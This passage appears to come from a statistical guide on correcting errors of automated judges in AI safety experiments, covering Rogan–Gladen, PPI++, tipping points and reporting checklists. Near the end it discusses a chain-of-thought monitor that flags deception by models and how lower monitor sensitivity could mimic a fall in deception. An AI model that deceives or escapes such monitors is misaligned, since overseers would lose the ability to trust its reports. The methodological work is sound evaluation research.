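| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference labels alone | 0.210 | 0.210 | ±9.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, each arm's own rates | 0.083 | 0.228 | ±8.0 |
| Difference correction | 0.065 | 0.122 | ±6.7 |
| PPI++ with the best weights | 0.060 | 0.109 | ±6.5 |

In the treatment arm, the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which also uses the judge's 1,000 labels, is less precise than an estimate from the raters' 200 labels alone. The two forms of PPI use the judge's labels more efficiently, and in this example the choice of weight makes little difference.

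If the team wants to describe only the replies in this experiment, the first term drops out and the margin for the difference correction falls to ±5.4 points. Mozer recommends choosing between the two targets deliberately, since an interval for one may not have the right coverage for the other.

*Efficient Inference* proves that, for any imperfect judge that is better than chance, the difference correction has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen, and that the best weight reduces it further. In its simulations of a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.60, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

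The paper also compared the methods on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. With reference labels for 41 to 49 comparisons, the 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for the unweighted correction and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. But an ordinary interval from the same human labels alone would be only about 24 to 26 points wide. The two judges had values of $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46, so no correction could gain much from their labels.

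Crayton ran into the same lack of precision when correcting the rates of unsupported claims under the Confidence and Neutral prompts. Each condition had its own Rogan–Gladen estimate, based on its 48 audited responses:

| | Automatic rate | Specificity in the audit | Corrected rate (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 39.7% | 0.960 | 37.2% (26.1 to 44.9) |
| Confidence | 51.0% | 0.821 | 40.3% (24.0 to 52.3) |
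| Difference (points) | +11.3 | | +3.2 (−14.6 to +19.7) |

The audit found no missed claims in either condition, so both estimated sensitivities were 1.00. Crayton's interval allows for lower true values. The specificities came from only 25 and 28 responses, and most of the correction depends on five false alarms under Confidence.

The direct estimate, from a language model's labels for all 300 pairs, was +7.0 points (+2.1 to +11.8). The corrected interval is about three and a half times as wide. It includes the direct estimate but also large effects in both directions, so Crayton declined to use the correction as the main result. The audited responses also came from a different sample than the 300 pairs, so the correction assumes that the error rates measured in that sample apply to the pairs.

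### How many labels a judge can save

The value of a judge's labels depends on their correlation with the reference labels. For yes-or-no labels, the squared correlation in one arm is

$$\rho^2 = \frac{J^2\,p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}.$$

If the judge has scored an unlimited number of outputs, PPI++ with the best weight needs $1-\rho^2$ times as many human labels as a human-only estimate. In the running example, $\rho^2$ is 0.72 in the baseline arm and 0.48 in the treatment arm, so using the judge reduces the number of labels needed by at most 72% and 48%, respectively.

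The corresponding share for Rogan–Gladen is $(1-\rho^2)/\rho^2$, which is below one only if $\rho^2$ exceeds one half. Lee and colleagues derive an equivalent condition. When sensitivity equals specificity, both must be at least 0.85 for the corrected judge to beat human labels alone at a true rate of 50%, 0.93 at 10%, and 0.98 at 2%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

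Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of reference labels needed by more than half. They found smaller reductions in practice. The limit is especially relevant to newly released models, which may be better than any available judge.

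In a safety experiment, the corresponding case is a judge whose accuracy is no higher than the share of safe outputs. Suppose 2% of outputs are unsafe, and the judge flags all of them along with an equal number of safe ones. Its accuracy is 98%, the same as a rule that passes everything. In this case $\rho^2$ is 0.49, so using the judge reduces the number of labels needed by at most 49%. No other above-chance judge with an accuracy of 98% or less would reduce it further.

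The condition is easy to meet when unsafe behaviour is rare. At a true rate of 2%, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 is only 94.9% accurate, and $\rho^2$ is 0.23. Compared with the reference labels alone, the methods would need the following numbers of labels:

| Method | Labels needed, relative to labels alone |
| --- | --- |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.77 |
| Difference correction | 2.5 |
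| Rogan–Gladen | 3.4 |

The weight hardly mattered at a true rate of 30%, but it is essential here. Its best value is 0.27, and a team that gave the judge labels full weight would need more than twice as many reference labels as a team that used no judge.

These limits apply when the team labels outputs at random. Mozer recommends a rule from survey sampling that assigns more labels to groups where the errors vary more. In the rare-behaviour example, about 40% of the labels would go to the 6.7% of outputs that the judge flags. In large samples, the team would then need about 27% as many labels as an estimate based only on human labels of randomly chosen outputs, a far larger reduction than any weight can give. The calculation with separate rates for flagged and passed outputs works for such a sample without further adjustment. However, if a small audit finds no unsafe outputs among the passed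 ones, the usual interval will be too narrow.

### Choosing between correction and more labels

Even a sound correction widens the margin of error. In the running example, the margin grows from ±3.9 points to ±6.5 after the best correction. If the bias were smaller than about 2.6 points, the uncorrected estimate would be closer to the truth on average. But the team doesn't know the bias in advance. If it corrected only after a test found significant bias, it would often leave a large bias in place, because an audit of 200 prompts misses a 6-point bias about half the time.

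A sensible default is to plan the correction before seeing the results, label a random sample of the same prompts in both arms, and use PPI++ with a separate weight for each arm. If the judge labels nearly all outputs correctly, this loses little precision. The Rogan–Gladen formula is mainly useful when the available labels come from a set whose true rate differs from the experiment's and the team has good evidence that the judge's error rates on that set match those in the experiment.

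Using the reference labels alone is better when $\rho^2$ is low in both arms. If $\rho^2$ is 0.1, using the judge reduces the number of labels needed by at most a tenth, which hardly justifies the extra assumptions about judge versions and weights. A small audit is another reason to use only the labels, because the estimated weight will be noisy.

Whether to buy more labels depends on the width of the corrected interval. These are the 95% margins in the running example, with 1,000 replies in each arm:

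| Labels per arm | Labels alone (points) | PPI++ (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | ±12.7 | ±8.6 |
| 200 | ±9.0 | ±6.5 |
| 400 | ±6.4 | ±5.1 |
| 1,000 | ±4.0 | ±4.0 |

If a method is worth using only when it cuts unsafe replies by 5 points, 200 labels per arm are too few to assess it, because an estimate of −5 would be compatible with no effect. With 400 labels per arm, the result would still be borderline. For a margin of ±3 points, labelling all 1,000 replies isn't enough, and the team would need about 1,800 prompts with reference labels for every reply.

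## How large an unmeasured difference would overturn a result

The corrections above need reference labels from both arms. A team that has labels only from the baseline model, or has only the judged rates from a published experiment, can't estimate the judge's bias. It can still calculate how much the judge's error rates would have to differ between arms for the result to disappear, and consider whether a difference that large is believable.

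### The tipping point

In the running example, the judge flags 30.5% of baseline replies and 24.5% of treatment replies. Suppose an audit of the baseline arm finds a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, which implies a true rate of 30%, but nobody has labelled any treatment replies. If the true effect is zero, both arms have the true rate $p_0$, and the bias formula becomes

$$\Delta^* = (Se_1 - Se_0)\,p_0 - (Sp_1 - Sp_0)(1-p_0).$$

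If specificity is also 0.95 in the treatment arm, the second term vanishes. The treated sensitivity at which the true effect is zero is then

$$Se_1 = Se_0 + \frac{\Delta^*}{p_0} = 0.90 - \frac{0.06}{0.30} = 0.70.$$

The tipping point is a sensitivity of 0.70 on the treatment replies. If the judge catches more than 70% of the unsafe ones, the method made the model safer, and if it catches fewer, the method made it less safe. We can't tell from the calculation which is the case, because the same judged rates would appear if the treated sensitivity were 0.90 and the true effect were −7.1 points. The tipping point would still be 0.70.

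Random variation makes the result more fragile than this figure suggests. The 95% interval for the measured effect runs from −9.9 to −2.1 points, so a bias of −2.1 points is enough to make the data compatible with no effect. A sensitivity gap of 7 points (0.021/0.30) would produce that bias, with a treated sensitivity of 0.83.

When the behaviour is rare, the tipping point for specificity matters more than the one for sensitivity. In the earlier example, where a method halves the unsafe rate from 2% to 1%, the judged rates are 6.7% and 5.85%. If specificity were the same in both conditions, the judge's sensitivity would have to fall from 0.90 at baseline to 0.475 under treatment to explain the whole difference. If sensitivity were the same, a rise in specificity from 0.95 to 0.959 would explain it.

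A weaker statement needs no labels. For any true rate, the gap term can't exceed the larger of the two gaps, so a measured effect of −6 points can't come entirely from the judge unless its sensitivity or specificity differs by at least 6 points between arms. If both gaps are smaller than the measured effect and the judge is better than chance in the baseline arm, the true effect has the same sign as the measured one, apart from random variation.

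### Which gaps are plausible

Sensitivity and specificity can both change, so a grid is more informative than a single tipping point. Each cell below gives the true effect, in percentage points, that would produce the measured effect of −6 if the judge had the sensitivity and specificity shown in the treatment arm. In the baseline arm, they stay at 0.90 and 0.95.

| Treated sensitivity | Specificity 0.90 | Specificity 0.95 | Specificity 0.97 | Specificity 0.99 |
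| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | −12.9 | −8.3 | −6.6 | −5.0 |
| 0.90 | −11.9 | −7.1 | −5.3 | −3.6 |
| 0.80 | −9.3 | −4.0 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| 0.70 | −5.8 | 0 | +2.1 | +4.1 |
| 0.60 | −1.0 | +5.5 | +7.7 | +9.8 |

In the lower right corner, the judge is more lenient towards the treated model, so it misses more unsafe replies and raises fewer false alarms. Each extra point of specificity reduces the sensitivity loss needed to erase the effect by 0.70/0.30, or 2.3 points. At a specificity of 0.99, a sensitivity of 0.79 on the treated model is enough to erase the effect.

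Experiments that changed outputs in similar ways can help show which cells are realistic. When Eiras, Zemour and colleagues had replies rewritten as stories, the HarmBench classifier's sensitivity fell by 24 points and its specificity rose by 8, while WildGuard's sensitivity fell by 10 points and its specificity rose by 6. A treatment that changes style this much could therefore produce a gap large enough to overturn the result. A 20-point gap is much less plausible if the replies in both arms are similar in style and severity. Reading replies from both arms can help the team choose a range of plausible gaps, which it should fix before calculating the effect.

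The judged rates also rule out some values. Each judged rate is a weighted average of the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, so if the judge is better than chance,

$$1 - Sp \le q \le Se.$$

Apart from random variation, a judge that flags 3% of an arm's outputs must have a specificity of at least 0.97 there.

Epidemiologists use the same approach to compare studies that seem to conflict. A study in the Faroe Islands had linked mothers' exposure to methylmercury with worse scores on children's neuropsychological tests, but a study in the Seychelles had not. *Estimating uncertainty in observational studies of associations between continuous variables* (Goodman, Barraj and colleagues, 2007) recalculated both studies' results for a picture-naming test under various assumed biases, including test scores that were wrong by different amounts at low and high exposure. The corrected results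 largely overlapped, so the two studies did not necessarily disagree. Researchers could use this approach to compare two safety papers that report different effects for the same method.

### Worst-case bounds

A simpler method sets a limit on the error in each judged rate, without separating sensitivity from specificity. If each rate may be off by at most $e$ in either direction, the effect may be off by $2e$, because one rate could be too high while the other is too low:

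$$\Delta^* - 2e \le \Delta \le \Delta^* + 2e.$$

In the running example, a limit of 3 points on the judge's error in each arm allows any true effect from −12 to 0 points. This range is reliable only if the errors stay within the limit. The actual signed errors are +0.5 points in the baseline arm and −5.5 points in the treatment arm, so a limit of 3 would be wrong for the treatment arm.

Crayton applied such bounds to the effects of follow-up prompts on unsupported claims. He measured these effects using labels from his main reference rater, Mistral Large 3, so the bounds concern that rater's errors rather than the automatic scorer's. He let each condition's rate be off by up to 5 points and counted how many of the 600 labels in each comparison would have to change to erase the effect.

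| Comparison | Effect (points) | Range with 5-point errors | Label changes that erase it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty-only minus Neutral | +2.3 | −7.7 to +12.3 | 7 |
| Confidence minus Neutral | +7.0 | −3.0 to +17.0 | 21 |
| Confidence minus Existence × Directness | −16.7 | −26.7 to −6.7 | 50 |

Only the third effect keeps its sign throughout the range. The same calculation can be expressed in labels. Each condition has 300 labels, so changing one label moves the effect by a third of a point, and changing 21 moves it by 7 points. Fewer changes would remove statistical significance. The interval for the second effect starts at +2.1 points, so about seven changes would bring its lower end to zero.

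Crayton calls the 5-point limit illustrative. It is close to his two raters' 4.75% disagreement rate, but he didn't derive it from that figure. At that rate, a typical comparison would contain about 28 disputed labels, more than enough to erase the second effect if they all counted against it. But they didn't, and the other rater's labels gave a larger effect of +10.7 points. Worst-case bounds don't account for disagreements that cancel out, so an effect that fails them may still be real.

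### Probabilistic bias analysis

A grid treats every cell alike, although some are more likely than others. Probabilistic bias analysis instead draws the error rates from stated distributions:

1. Choose a distribution for the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each arm.
2. Draw one value of each, along with a judged rate for each arm that reflects random variation.
3. Calculate the true rates with the Rogan–Gladen formula and subtract them to get the effect.
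4. Repeat this thousands of times, then report the median effect and the range that contains the middle 95%.

If many draws give impossible true rates, the chosen distributions conflict with the data, so the team should report how many such draws there were instead of silently dropping them.

Suppose the team ignores random variation in the judged rates and treats only the judge's sensitivity in the treatment condition as uncertain, with every value from 0.60 to 0.95 equally likely. The median effect is then −3.1 points, and the 95% range is −8.1 to +4.9. The method fails to improve safety in 29% of draws, those with a sensitivity below 0.70. If the team instead assumes a range of 0.80 to 0.95, the median is −6.4, the 95% range is −8.2 to −4.1, and every draw shows an improvement. Both analyses use the same data, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed range.

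The two arms' error rates should usually be correlated, because the same judge scores both. If both sensitivities have a standard deviation of 5 points and the team draws them independently, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 7.1 points, compared with 3.2 points if the draws have a correlation of 0.8. Independent draws would therefore produce large gaps much more often than the team may believe they occur.

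Crayton used a calculation of this form, with 200,000 draws, to correct the effect for Confidence minus Neutral, and 68.5% of the draws gave a positive effect. He based his distributions on audited responses from each condition. Without labels, the distributions are only opinions, and the percentage of draws above or below zero is no more reliable than those opinions. *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (Hochstedler Webb and Wells, 2024) cites earlier work showing that corrections tend to perform poorly when the assumed distributions for sensitivity and specificity are wrong.

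Their own method estimates the error rates without reference labels and lets them vary with known features such as the arm. It must assume that sensitivity and specificity sum to more than one, because the model fits equally well with the meanings of the two true labels swapped. Two judged rates are not enough for this method, which also needs features that predict the true outcome, such as a numerical risk score for each prompt, and a regression model of how they predict it. If that regression model is wrong, the estimated error rates can be wrong too, and the team has no reference labels to check them against.

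### The fewest wrong labels that change a test

Heng and Shaw developed a method that makes no assumptions about how the errors arise. Its inputs are each subject's arm and measured outcome, the way the experiment assigned subjects to arms, the statistical test, and the test's significance level. It then uses integer programming, a type of optimisation in which the unknowns are whole numbers, to search for the smallest set of errors in the measured outcomes that, if corrected, would reverse the test's result.

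The method reports three main results:

- The **minimal alteration number** is the smallest number of wrong outcomes that could reverse the verdict.
- The **warning accuracy** is the corresponding share of correct outcomes. If the measurement is more accurate than this, its errors can't have changed the verdict.
- The **sensitivity weights** are the shares of false positives and false negatives from each arm in the smallest set of errors.

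Checking every possible pattern of misdiagnosis would be impossible for large experiments because it would repeat the work for many equivalent patterns. If two people had the same treatment and the same measured outcome, for example, it doesn't matter which one the doctors misdiagnosed. Heng and Shaw's program instead works with counts of people who share a treatment and measured outcome, and it usually took a few seconds in simulations averaging 10,000 subjects.

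A very small $p$-value doesn't guarantee a robust result. In one example, only one of 1,001 people receives the treatment, and only that person has a positive outcome. The $p$-value is below 0.001, but if that outcome were wrong, all the evidence would disappear. In another example, an experiment with a $p$-value of 1/144 depends on one outcome, while an experiment of the same size with a $p$-value of 1/100 depends on two.

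Their main application is the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, with its two puzzling findings about finasteride:

| | Fewer cancers with finasteride | More high-grade cancers with finasteride |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men analysed | 9,060 | 9,037 |
| Wrong diagnoses needed to reverse the verdict | 147 | 11 |
| Warning accuracy | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| Missed cancers in the set | 132 on finasteride | 9 on placebo |
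| False diagnoses in the set | 15 on placebo | 2 on finasteride |

The type of error matters as well as the number of errors. Finasteride shrinks the prostate, which makes a biopsy more likely to find an existing cancer, so doctors probably missed more cancers in the placebo group. This could explain the apparent rise in high-grade cancer with finasteride, but error could explain the preventive effect only if doctors had missed many more cancers in the finasteride group. Heng and Shaw conclude that the preventive effect is the more reliable finding and that the rise in high-grade cancer is more likely to come from differential error.

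In the running example, 21 wrong labels out of 2,000 could make the measured effect non-significant, for instance if the judge missed 21 unsafe replies in the treatment arm. This assumes the test treats the replies as independent. The warning accuracy is therefore about 99%. The judge's actual accuracy is 90.5%, so it fails this check, as most judges would. The verdict may still be right, because the calculation assumes that the errors occur where they would weaken the result most. The method also works for paired experiments, which have two replies per prompt, if the team uses McNemar's test.

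Researchers can do a similar calculation before an experiment. In Heng and Shaw's simulations with about 2,000 subjects in large groups, accuracy had to be above about 98% to guarantee the right verdict when the outcome rates were 30% and 40%. When the rates were 30% and 60%, it had to be above about 91%.

### A study of refusals

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, applied a differential-error analysis to a judge's labels. He asked whether users are less likely to continue a conversation after a chatbot refuses a request. He used conversation logs from 15 models to compare users whose requests a model refused with users whose similar requests the same model answered. A language model judged whether each first reply was a refusal, with the WildGuard classifier as a fallback.

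In this study the judge labels the treatment, which is whether the model refused. The outcome, whether the user sent another message, comes directly from the logs. The judge's error is differential if its mistakes about refusals are related to whether users continue. This could happen with partial refusals, where the model declines the request but offers something else.

Kireyev calculated two tipping points for each estimate. Let $m_1$ be the share of users who continued after a labelled refusal, and $\mu_0$ the estimated share who would have continued without one. Suppose that some labelled refusals were really answers, and that none of those users continued. Removing them raises the continuation rate among the remaining refusals, which reaches $\mu_0$ when the mislabelled share is

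$$\varepsilon_{FP} = 1 - \frac{m_1}{\mu_0}.$$

For hidden refusals among the labelled answers, the worst case is that all of those users continued, which gives

$$\varepsilon_{FN} = \frac{\mu_0 - m_1}{1 - m_1}.$$

He then compared these thresholds with how often WildGuard disagreed with the main labels. Four of the seven statistically significant effects were:

| Model | Effect on continuing (points) | False refusals needed | WildGuard disagreement | Hidden refusals needed | WildGuard disagreement |
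| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | −17.4 | 51.3% | 11.7% | 20.8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (January 2024) | −9.8 | 31.5% | 4.5% | 12.5% | 1.9% |
| Vicuna-13b | −7.1 | 24.0% | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o, risky prompts | −2.9 | 28.9% | 12.5% | 3.1% | 2.4% |

The GPT-4 result looks robust to either type of error. It would not take many more hidden refusals than WildGuard found to overturn the last two results, but only if every affected user continued. When Kireyev repeated the analysis with WildGuard's labels alone, the GPT-4o effect remained significant at −2.1 points, but the Vicuna effect shrank to −1.8, with an interval from −7.7 to +4.0.

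The formula for false refusals also overestimated how much error it would take to flip the sign. It holds $\mu_0$ fixed, but relabelling a refusal as an answer changes the comparison group too. When Kireyev changed the labels and reran the full analysis for two models, the sign flipped at 17.6% instead of the predicted 31.5% for GPT-4-Turbo, and at 24.5% instead of 28.9% for GPT-4o. Both thresholds were still at least twice the observed disagreement.

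Without human labels, Kireyev could not measure how often the two judges made the same mistakes. Each threshold also covers only one type of error, and a mixture of both types could erase an effect with less of each.

### Checking a tipping point with a few labels

A small audit can sometimes rule out a tipping point even if it can't measure the bias precisely. In the running example, 67 randomly chosen treatment replies would contain about 20 unsafe ones. If the judge flagged 18 of those 20, a sensitivity of 0.70, the tipping point, would be unlikely, because a judge with that sensitivity would flag 18 or more only 3.5% of the time. If it flagged 14, the best estimate of its sensitivity would be 0.70, and the audit wouldn't rule out the tipping point.

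The same audit would provide little evidence about the stricter threshold of 0.83, where the data become compatible with no effect. A judge with that sensitivity would catch at least 18 of 20 about 31% of the time.

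## What to report

Readers can't rerun a team's audit, so the paper has to give them enough detail to check it. For an experiment with yes-or-no labels, they need the following:

| Item | Why readers need it |
| --- | --- |
| The judge's exact version, prompt and settings, any fallback judge, and the share of unreadable verdicts in each arm | To repeat the scoring and see whether both arms went through the same pipeline |
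| How the team drew the audit sample | Error rates from hard cases or flagged outputs don't describe the whole experiment |
| Who labelled the sample, and whether they knew the arm, the judge's verdict or the hypothesis | Biased raters can hide a biased judge |
| The four counts for each arm | To recalculate every error rate |
| Sensitivity and specificity in each arm, with intervals | To see which kind of error differs and how precisely the audit measured it |
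| $b_1 - b_0$, with its interval | To see how far the judge's errors shifted the effect |
| The raw and corrected effects, side by side | To see how much the conclusion depends on the correction |
| The tipping point | To see how large a gap in error rates would remove the effect |

The first four items need no labels beyond those the team already has, so even a team with a small budget should report them. When labels are scarce, the corrected effect is the first item to drop, because its interval may be too wide to be useful. The tipping point matters more in that case, but adds little after a large audit of both arms. If the team has labelled only baseline outputs, it should report that arm's counts, the raw effect and the tipping point.

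The audit should check the final label used to compute the effect. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) explains that its judges make several decisions for each label, so most of the decisions could be right while their combination is wrong. If a label depends on three decisions that are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, all three are right only 86% of the time. The paper validates its final labels against four human raters, including the first author, and two language models, and reports agreement with each group separately.

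A correlation between the judge's scores and human scores can't replace error rates. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological risk evaluations, offers sample wording in which three experts grade a random 10% of responses (192 of 1,920) and their grades correlate with the automatic grader's at about 0.8 on average. The wording describes the sample and raters clearly. But if a grader added one point to every score in one arm, the correlation within each arm would stay the same, while the difference between the arms would be wrong by a point.

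Other lists cover parts of the problem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks for the judge's model, prompt and configuration, and for how the team classified refusals and unreadable outputs. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey about getting web content into AI-generated answers, recommends blinding the judge to the condition, reporting sensitivity and specificity, and keeping one measure that doesn't depend on a judge. It doesn't ask for separate error rates in each condition, which are needed to compare treatment with baseline.

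### Two published proposals

Crayton's protocol has seven steps, which a team applies separately to each comparison it wants to report:

1. Before seeing the effect, write down the label's definition, both prompts, the models, the scoring pipeline, the audit plan and the tolerance for scoring bias.
2. Draw a sample from both arms that represents the experiment, and keep any collection of hard cases separate.
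3. Hide the hypotheses and the automatic labels from the raters, and have two raters label a shared subset.
4. Publish the four counts for each arm, and show how often each arm used the fallback judge and how that judge performed.
5. Estimate the effect on the same cases from the automatic labels and from the reference labels, and report the difference.
6. Apply four tests and decide what to do with the result.
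7. Validate again whenever the prompts, judge, models or raters change.

The split in step 4 shows whether unequal use of a fallback judge could bias the comparison. In Crayton's sample of difficult responses, F1 was 0.76 for those scored by rules and 0.55 for the 48% that went to the fallback judge. The fallback judge received the harder cases, so its lower F1 may not mean it is the worse scorer.

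The tests in step 6 ask whether the two prompts make the intended comparison, whether the audit measured errors in each arm, whether its results apply to the experiment's outputs, and whether the effect holds on the same cases. The team then chooses one of four outcomes:

- **Retain** the result if it passes every test.
- **Qualify** it if it fails the strict rule but passes a weaker one set in advance, such as keeping the same sign.
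- **Reject** it if a sufficiently reliable audit of the same cases contradicts it.
- **Quarantine** it if the prompts, raters or audit can't answer the question.

Crayton set aside the comparison between the Authority and Existence prompts. On 100 matched pairs, the rate of unsupported claims was 15.0 points higher under Authority, according to the reference labels (95% interval 6.3 to 24.3). But the Existence prompt allowed hypothetical answers, so it was not a neutral baseline for measuring pressure, and more accurate labels could not fix that.

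Fiedler's checklist is about comparing the accuracy of two models. It asks a team to:

1. State whether the estimate is corrected, and how.
2. Distinguish an estimate for one model from a comparison between models.
3. State whether the models share one set of error rates, and how many labels those rates came from.
4. Give intervals and explain which sources of randomness they cover.
5. Report sensitivity, specificity and Youden's $J$ for each model, with intervals.
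6. Report the difference in $J$, with its interval.
7. Make a weaker claim if $J$ is low or differs substantially.

The two proposals overlap less than their lengths suggest:

| Item | Crayton | Fiedler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge version and prompt | Yes | No |
| How the audit sample was drawn | Yes | Only its size and whether the models share it |
| Blinding of raters | To the hypotheses and automatic labels, but not explicitly to the arm | No |
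| Four counts per arm | Yes | No |
| Sensitivity and specificity per arm | Follow from the counts | Yes |
| $J$ per arm and the difference in $J$ | No | Yes |
| Bias in the effect, with its interval | Yes | No |
| Tipping point | No | No |

The difference in $J$ is a poor substitute for the bias in the effect. It adds the two gaps in error rates:

$$J_1 - J_0 = (Se_1 - Se_0) + (Sp_1 - Sp_0).$$

The gap term in the measured effect is instead $p_1$ times the sensitivity gap minus $(1-p_1)$ times the specificity gap.

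If sensitivity falls and specificity rises, the two changes cancel in $J$ but add up in the effect. This is how the earlier judge with a $J$ of 0.75 in both arms produced a false effect of −10 points. Conversely, if 30% of treatment outputs are unsafe, a 14-point drop in sensitivity and a 6-point drop in specificity lower $J$ by 0.20 but cancel in the effect.

Fiedler's engineering questions provide a real example. Mistral Large had lower specificity and 5.5 points higher sensitivity for Gemma's answers than for Qwen's. Both gaps raised Gemma's judged accuracy, because a positive label there means "correct". The raw comparison put Gemma 9.3 points ahead (5.6 to 12.8), but its true lead was 1.2 points. Item 5 would have alerted a careful reader, but item 6 alone would not have, because the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero.

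Crayton's protocol has the opposite weakness, because it can pass a judge that would hide most of a real difference. On Fiedler's law questions, Mistral Large overestimated each model's accuracy by about 39 points. These errors cancelled, so the raw difference was +2.5 points and the true one +2.6. The comparison would probably pass Crayton's test on the same cases, although $J$ was only 0.14 for one model and 0.18 for the other. With $J$ that low in both arms, a true difference of 20 points would appear as only about 3. Readers could see the problem in the published counts, but none of the four tests requires a minimum $J$.

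Crayton also leaves "sufficiently reliable" undefined and gives no universal tolerance, so one team could reject a result that another would quarantine. The protocol is expensive too, as his paired audit took 2,400 ratings. He suggests first making the audit large enough to confirm or reject the sign of the effect, then buying more labels only if the result needs a correction.

### A model report

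Suppose the team in the running example labels both replies to 400 randomly chosen prompts, and the counts match their expected values. Its table could look like this, with 95% intervals in parentheses:

| | Baseline | Treatment | Treatment minus baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replies scored by the judge | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Judged unsafe rate | 30.5% | 24.5% | −6.0 points (−9.9 to −2.1) |
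| Replies audited | 400 | 400 | |
| Unsafe, flagged | 108 | 84 | |
| Unsafe, passed | 12 | 36 | |
| Safe, flagged | 14 | 14 | |
| Safe, passed | 266 | 266 | |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 (0.83 to 0.94) | 0.70 (0.61 to 0.77) | −0.20 (−0.30 to −0.10) |
| Specificity | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.00 (−0.04 to +0.04) |
| Signed error | +0.5 points | −5.5 points | −6.0 points (−10.2 to −1.8) |
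| Corrected unsafe rate | 30.0% (26.6 to 33.4) | 30.0% (26.2 to 33.8) | 0.0 points (−5.1 to +5.1) |

The results paragraph could read:

> Judge-3 (version 3.1, temperature 0, prompt in Appendix B) scored all 2,000 replies in one shuffled run and returned a readable verdict for each. The share of replies it flagged as unsafe was 6.0 percentage points lower in the treatment arm than in the baseline arm (95% interval for the difference −9.9 to −2.1). To check the judge, two outside raters labelled both replies to each of 400 randomly drawn prompts without knowing the arm, the judge's verdict or our hypothesis, and a third settled their disagreements. The judge caught 90% of unsafe baseline replies but only 70% of unsafe treatment replies. We estimate that its errors shifted the effect by −6.0 points (−10.2 to −1.8). After correction with PPI++, using a separate weight for each arm, the effect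 is 0.0 points (−5.1 to +5.1). With the judge's other error rates held fixed, the effect disappears at a treatment sensitivity of 0.70, which matches our estimate. We found no evidence that the method makes the model safer, but a change of up to about 5 points in either direction remains possible.

The corrected interval reflects uncertainty from both the judged replies and the audit labels, as Lee and colleagues recommend. The intervals in the last column treat the two arms as independent. A team with the actual data should use the paired bootstrap, because readers can't recover the pairing from the counts.

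### Wording for three outcomes

A claim that the judge's errors are similar needs a tolerance set in advance. Suppose another experiment has a measured effect of −10.2 points, and the method would still be worth using at −5. The team sets a tolerance of ±5 points, and an audit of 400 prompts supports this wording:

> The judge's errors shifted the measured effect by an estimated +1.8 points (90% interval −1.1 to +4.6). This is within the ±5-point margin we set in advance, so judge error alone is too small to change our conclusion. We did not test whether the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal in the two arms.

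For the running example, where the audit shows that the errors differ, the team could write:

> The judge caught a share of the unsafe replies that was 20 percentage points lower in the treatment arm than in the baseline arm (95% interval 10 to 30). This made the method look safer than it is, so we report the corrected effect as our main result.

Now suppose the team had audited only 100 prompts. Raters find 30 unsafe replies in each arm, and the judge misses 3 in the baseline arm and 9 in the treatment arm. It also flags 4 safe replies in each arm. This audit is too small to tell:

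> We can't tell from our audit whether judge error explains the measured effect. The estimated bias is −6.0 points (95% interval −14.7 to +2.7), so it could account for all of the effect or none of it. The effect would disappear if the judge caught only 70% of unsafe treatment replies, and the audit is compatible with a rate anywhere from 52% to 83%. We treat the measured effect as provisional.

Fisher's test on those 3 and 9 misses gives a $p$-value of 0.10. Reporting that the error rates "did not differ significantly" and then treating them as equal would be a mistake, because the 20-point gap in the judge's sensitivity remains.

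Even a $p$-value of 1 doesn't show that two error rates are equal. Crayton compared the scorer's false-positive rates under Existence (3 of 32) and Authority (1 of 20), and Fisher's test gave $p = 1.000$. Yet a standard confidence interval for the difference runs from 15 points lower under Existence to 20 points higher.

### Three examples of current reporting

*SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models follow research-integrity norms when users phrase requests in five different ways. Three people labelled 1,000 responses, 200 for each phrasing, using the same rubric as the two judges. GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority label on 90.8% of the responses for which it gave a valid verdict, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5%. Agreement was lowest for the covert phrasing.

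This audit covers every condition equally and reports how many verdicts were valid, 997 for one judge and 973 for the other. The agreement rate doesn't show whether errors raise or lower a condition's rate, but the four counts for each phrasing would. With 90% agreement on 200 responses, the 20 wrong labels could move a condition's rate by up to 10 points in either direction. In the full study, the two judges agreed with each other on 96.3% of the responses that both had validly scored, more often than either agreed with people in the audit, so they may share some errors.

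OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares deception in gpt-5-thinking and an earlier model, o3. A monitor read the models' written reasoning in conversations representative of real use and flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On an internal dataset, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its sensitivity at 84%. The passage on the monitor gives one pooled figure for each measure, without counts, intervals or a split by model.

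It also doesn't give the share of deceptive conversations in that dataset, which affects precision. If half of them had been deceptive, the two figures would imply a false-positive rate of about 20%. The rate must have been lower in the real conversations, because the monitor flagged only 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses there. If its precision there was 81% for both models and its sensitivity was 84% for o3, its sensitivity for gpt-5-thinking would have to be about 37% to explain the whole reduction. A difference that large seems unlikely without a major change in how the model writes its reasoning, but separate audits would settle the question.

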